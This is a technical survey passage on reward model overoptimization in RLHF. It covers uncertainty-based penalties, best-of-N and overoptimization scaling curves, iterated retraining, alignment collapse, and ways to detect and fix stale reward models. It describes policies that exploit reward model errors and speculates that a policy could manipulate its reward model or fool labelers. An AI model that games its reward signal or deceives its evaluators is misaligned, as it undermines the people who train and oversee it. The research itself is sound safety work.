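Uncertainty alone doesn't justify caution either. The paper's other derivation uses Bayesian inference without an opponent and gives β log(average of e^(r/β)), which raises the scores of uncertain responses. With β at 1, B would score 3.63. Lowering them instead requires the additional assumption that the errors will work against the developer, which is plausible when a policy is being optimized for high scores. The paper explains what the rules assume, but it has no experiments to show which one works best.

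### Making uncertain rewards harder to pursue

Banerjee's group leaves the reward unchanged and strengthens the KL penalty for uncertain responses. Their objective is

r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where σ² is the variance across the ensemble. If A and B both become 20 times as probable as they were at the start, the penalty is 0.03 for A and about 9.2 for B.

They trained 80 small GPT-2 policies with this penalty and 80 with an ordinary one, using an ensemble of ten reward models. A larger reward model provided the gold reward. The share of policies that ended up worse than the starting policy fell from 29% to 5%, but the average gold rewards, 0.34 and 0.31, were too close to show a real difference.

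The method may work partly by keeping policies closer to where they started. The ordinary penalty has a weight of 1 and the new one a weight of σ², so a high average variance would restrain the policy on nearly every response. Comparing the two methods at the same average KL divergence would show whether knowing which responses are uncertain helps.

### When a conservative starting policy may backfire

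Developers can also be cautious before reinforcement learning begins by keeping the policy close to its reference model during DPO. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this worsened later exploitation of a learned reward.

One study trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with DPO at three values of β, with higher values keeping the policy closer to the reference model. It then trained each version on the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models and measured the policy's accuracy on grade-school math problems. "Damage" is the sum of the amounts by which the learned reward exceeded accuracy, with both measured relative to their starting values.

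| β in DPO | Damage | Average disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The paper's measurements don't support its conclusion that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied and pushes them away from the reward models' training data, which makes the scores easier to exploit. The randomness of the policies' word choices was almost identical at all three settings, and the high-β policy's responses were closer to the training data. The proof that a higher β reduces randomness in fact shows that it increases randomness.

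The damage figures are also doubtful. At the lowest β, the gap between relative reward and relative accuracy fell to about −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would explain this, because the measure divides by the starting value plus a tiny constant. The damage total ignores negative gaps, which may be why the low-β policy looks safer. The strength of the KL penalty in the second stage also depended on β, so the runs differed in more than their starting policies.

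With three runs and no reported repeats, damage would increase in this order by chance one time in six. The result is therefore weak evidence that a conservative starting policy causes harm, but it is a reason to test such a policy rather than assume it is safe. It also isn't evidence against cautious scoring, because the policies were trained on the ensemble's mean score, with no penalty for disagreement among its members.

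## Optimizing against a reward model as the policy changes

As a policy trains on a reward model's scores, its responses become less like the ones people compared. A reward model becomes *stale* when its scores are no longer reliable for the policy's current responses, even though the reward model's weights haven't changed.

### Why rare errors matter most

As the section on DPO explained, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), then normalizes. Suppose 0.1% of the starting policy's responses are bad, and the reward model scores them 2 points above the other responses, which all have the same score. With β at 0.25, the bad responses' probability relative to the others grows by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, so they make up about 75% of the new policy's output. A test on the starting policy's responses would rarely include them. *How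 Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about standard error measures, which weight each response by its original probability.

Comparisons are also scarce for high-scoring responses. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. Scarce data may be one reason, but two good responses are also harder to tell apart.

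A reward model can become outdated for some prompts before others. In an early version of Anthropic's project, the policy's scores on harmful requests reached the top of the range in the training data, while its scores on ordinary requests were still typical. The policy responded to anything remotely sensitive with the same exaggerated answers, such as recommending therapy whenever users expressed displeasure. Labelers had picked the more harmful response in each pair, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces another case of overoptimization to a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly.

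### Measuring how far best-of-N moves

The first section gave the KL divergence of best-of-N as log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural) for 16 responses. The derivation ranks all possible responses by score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single random response is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of N has rank v with density N·v^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which simplifies to the formula.

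The derivation assumes that no single response is common enough to appear several times. If a question has only two possible answers, each with a 50% chance, best-of-16 almost always returns the higher-scoring one. Its KL divergence is then about log 2, or 0.69 nats, so the formula can greatly overstate the change when answers are short. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives bounds for the general case.

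### The overoptimization curves

Using the gold reward model described in the first section, Gao and colleagues measured in 2022 how the gold reward changes as optimization continues. Their proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gain in gold reward:

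- best-of-N: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. A larger b means that the gain disappears sooner. With made-up values of 1 for a and 0.25 for b, best-of-N gives:

| N | KL divergence | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

In this example, 16 responses give 90% of the maximum gain, and a very large search loses a third of it. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, then tested its prediction for 60,000. That test is better evidence than a fit to existing data.

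Policies could be optimized further against larger reward models before the gold reward began to fall. In reinforcement learning, a was about the same for every proxy, but b fell as the proxies grew. The gold reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b·d. If a is 0.3, lowering b from 0.10 to 0.08 raises the KL divergence at the peak from 55 to 245 nats and the gain from 0.74 to 1.25. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence.

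Gao's group distinguishes several reasons why a proxy's score can overstate the gain. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, selecting high-scoring answers favors those whose scores the noise happened to raise. When both are normally distributed and the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, each point of proxy gain brings 0.8 points of gold reward. Such noise makes the gain smaller than the proxy indicates but never makes the gold reward fall. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to a pattern that stops holding outside the training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in the comparisons, but not at the lengths the policy eventually reaches.

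DPO also overoptimizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fit DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. Correcting for length didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

All of these experiments used older models. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

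### How much optimization the comparisons can support

The 2022 experiments didn't produce a clean formula for the effect of dataset size, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

The theory imagines a pool of responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant, and the starting policy chooses among the relevant responses without any information about their rewards. The paper proves that

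gain ≤ s√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof finds two separate limits, and the smaller one applies:

1. The KL budget limits the gain. For any quantity f, the average under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the starting policy. Let f be t times a response's reward above the mean. Because the rewards are normally distributed, the gain is at most K/t + ts²/2 for every positive t. The best choice of t gives s√(2K).
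2. The data also limits the gain. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses. For a response that nobody compared, the best estimate of its reward is the mean, so the policy can't do better on average than by choosing the best relevant response among those people compared. There are about 2pM of these, and the expected maximum of n normal draws is at most s√(2 log n) above the mean. A more careful version of this step gives the term log(1 + 2pM).

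The KL budget should therefore grow in proportion to log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would allow about 2.3 more nats, though the theory doesn't include a way to measure p for a real dataset.

More data helps only slowly. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons, so that M goes from 600 to 300,000, increases √log M by a factor of only about 1.4, from 2.5 to 3.6.

To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Each proxy then picked the best of N responses to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and the researchers recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any N. The table shows how well each formula fit the smallest proxy's results, with 1 being a perfect fit.

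| Formula | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly show strongly diminishing returns, but for this proxy they don't establish whether the gains grow as √log M or log M. When the team added noise that changed a third of the labels, log M fit the smallest proxy slightly better. With the two larger proxies and noise-free labels, statistical tests favored √log M. Every fitted curve also includes a constant, so the measured gains did not necessarily grow by exactly 1.4 times.

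### Are the rewards independent and normally distributed?

Gold rewards for real responses aren't quite normally distributed. For all four prompts examined, the tail of low scores was longer than the tail of high scores.

The independence assumption is the more serious problem, because the proof's second step depends on it. If rewards are independent, comparing two responses gives no information about a third. But a reward model is useful only because similar responses tend to deserve similar rewards. The 128 test prompts weren't in the training data, so nobody had compared the responses to them. Taken literally, the theory implies that the proxies couldn't improve results on those prompts, but they did. The formula may still describe how reward models behave, but the proof doesn't explain why it fits.

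The experiment also increased M by raising the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might have a different effect. The researchers tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates reinforcement learning, but didn't train a policy.

The theory also doesn't predict that too much optimization does harm. The theory's ideal proxy gives each response the gold reward expected from the data, so optimizing harder than the data supports neither raises nor lowers the average gold reward. The fall in the 2022 curves requires a proxy with systematic errors.

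### Collecting comparisons from the current policy

Developers can update a reward model with *on-policy data*, meaning comparisons between responses from the current policy. Bai and colleagues did this in 2022 with *iterated online RLHF*, in which they trained a policy, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they collected responses from several versions of the policy at once.

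To check that the benefit didn't come simply from more data, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings. One used a reward model trained on 44,000 comparisons, mostly of responses from early models. The other used a reward model trained on 44,000 comparisons split evenly among the early data, best-of-N responses and responses from RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

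Meta also collected comparisons in batches for its chat model and held out 1,000 examples from each batch for testing (*Llama 2*, 2023). A fresh test set can reveal a loss of accuracy that a fixed one would not.

Reward models can transfer poorly from one batch to the next. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers repeated retraining of chat models in production, reports that reward models' accuracy on later batches was only about 55% to 60% for static chats and 50% to 55% for interactive ones. Chat labels are noisy, so outdated reward models may not explain all of the low accuracy. Adding new batches didn't make the reward models forget the old ones.

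Gao's group used its reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model. If developers cover the same total distance d in k rounds, training a new reward model for each round, the gain is b·d·log k higher than in a single run. With a at 0.3 and b at 0.1, one run to 55 nats gains 0.74, while four rounds would gain about 1.8. The estimate assumes that every new reward model is equally robust and that the distances from each round add up.

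### What to keep between rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of retraining with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxies had 70 or 160 million, and each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts.

| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Newest comparisons, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Everything worked best |
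| Reward model | Newest model, all models' average or minimum score, or their averaged weights | Little difference between the newest model and averaging at 70 million parameters; average and minimum scores improved most at 160 million |
| Starting policy | Original fine-tuned model, last round's policy, or a blend | The original was most reliable |

In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the policy had moved about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive at that distance with all three choices of training data. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained.

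Keeping everything also meant training on four times as much data by the last round, so the result doesn't show that old comparisons are as valuable as new ones. Bai's group held the amount of data fixed, so its result is better evidence for including fresh responses.

Continuing from last round's policy saves computation but carries over its faults. In the simulation, policies that had overoptimized didn't recover, partly because their responses had become too uniform for further training to improve. Blending the old policy's weights with its starting weights gave steady gains on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover. Restarting from the original model avoids carrying over faults but discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds. The simulation used very small models, so a developer should test the choice of starting policy again at full size.

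### When retraining reinforces an error

Retraining the reward model creates a feedback loop, because the policy generates the responses that the next reward model is trained on. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) defines *alignment collapse* as a failure in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting responses strengthens those errors.

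Retraining on accurate labels for an overrated response should normally lower its score, but it may not if the reward model is too small or inflexible to fit people's true preferences. In simulations with a small neural network, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model could not represent the true reward, and a larger reward model often improved ordinary retraining substantially. A developer who sees signs of collapse therefore has good reason to try a more capable reward model first.

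Gauthier and colleagues propose changing the policy's objective as well. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed. Their method, *foresighted policy optimization*, adds a term for how a response would change the next reward model. For a reward model trained on ratings, a simplified version is

correction = −[r(x, y) − u(x, y)] · g,

where u is the response's true value and g measures how easily training changes its score. If a response scores 3, its true value is 1 and g is 0.5, the correction is −1. An underrated response gets a bonus instead.

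Developers don't know u, so the researchers also propose a *lookahead* correction, which uses the change in score between two successive versions of the reward model. If the previous version gave a response 3.0 and the current one gives it 2.4, the correction is −0.6. This assumes that if a score has just fallen, it is still too high. The developer chooses the weight of either correction.

The researchers tested a version for preference pairs on a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight responses, and training made the highest-scoring one more probable. A frozen Llama model provided the preference labels. Another language model then compared the final policies' answers to 817 TruthfulQA questions.

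| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true preferences vs. ordinary retraining | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead correction vs. ordinary retraining | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |

The first result is an unrealistic best case, because the correction used the labeling model's preferences to identify overrated responses. The lookahead result is the relevant one for developers, but it is weak, with a p-value of 0.029 in a one-sided test that would be 0.057 in a two-sided test. The reward model's language network was also frozen, which limits what retraining can correct. The win rates don't show whether ordinary retraining had caused a collapse.

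The theory requires the reward model to have a single best set of weights, which large neural networks generally don't have. It also requires accurate labels, but a policy that benefits from influencing the next reward model could in principle do so by writing responses that fool the labelers.

Some methods update the reward model without new human labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the reward model's own scores to sort the policy's latest responses into good and bad, drops the ambiguous ones, and trains the scoring layer on the rest. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead feeds the policy's hidden states to the reward model, so that its scores can adapt as the policy changes. Either method may help the reward model track the policy, but if it already scores apologies too highly, its own scores can't be used to detect the error.

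### Signs of staleness

The most direct test is to save several versions of the policy during training and have people compare their responses. If the reward keeps rising but people stop preferring the newer versions, the reward model no longer reflects people's preferences among that policy's responses.

Bai and colleagues also used a test that needs no new labels. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the policy with rewards from the first model and used the second only to score the policy's responses. The two models gave similar scores early in training, but later the second gave lower scores than the first, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the first. Larger reward models were more robust to this. The test can miss errors that both models share.

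For tasks with known answers, developers can compare rewards with correctness throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, using 25,600 responses from a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. If the reward had risen above the accuracy and the gap had kept growing, that would have been a warning. The run was short, and the method doesn't work for open-ended requests, which have no answer key.

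*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends monitoring KL divergence and examples with extreme rewards as well. Reading the highest-scoring responses to a few dozen prompts can reveal a repeated apology or opening line that the average reward would not show.

### What to do about a stale reward model

1. Stop earlier. Developers can return to the last version of the policy that people preferred. In the experiments by Gao's group, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty allowed a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence but no higher gold reward. The group cautions that this may depend on the training settings. Penalizing disagreement within an ensemble can also slow the policy down.
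2. Bound the reward. One way is to replace the score with σ(r(x, y) − r(x, reference)), where the reference is an ordinary response to the same prompt. A lead of 2 points then earns 0.88 and a lead of 5 earns 0.99, so extreme scores bring little extra benefit. In the example at the start of this section, the bad response would reach about 0.5% of the policy's output instead of 75%. Part of this protection comes from shrinking all differences in reward, which works like a stronger KL penalty. Bounding also leaves the ranking unchanged, so it doesn't help best-of-N.
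3. Relabel. People should compare the current policy's highest-scoring responses with ordinary ones, because random pairs may contain few of the errors the policy exploits. If the prompts have changed too, domain adaptation can make use of unlabeled examples, but it still needs a labeled test set.
4. Retrain. The new reward model should learn from the old and new comparisons together, and the safest starting point for the next policy is the original fine-tuned model. Generative judges need the same checks, since policies can overoptimize against them as well. If people still don't prefer the new policy after another round, more rounds with the same labels and reward model are unlikely to help, and the developer should look for errors in the labels or try a more capable reward model.
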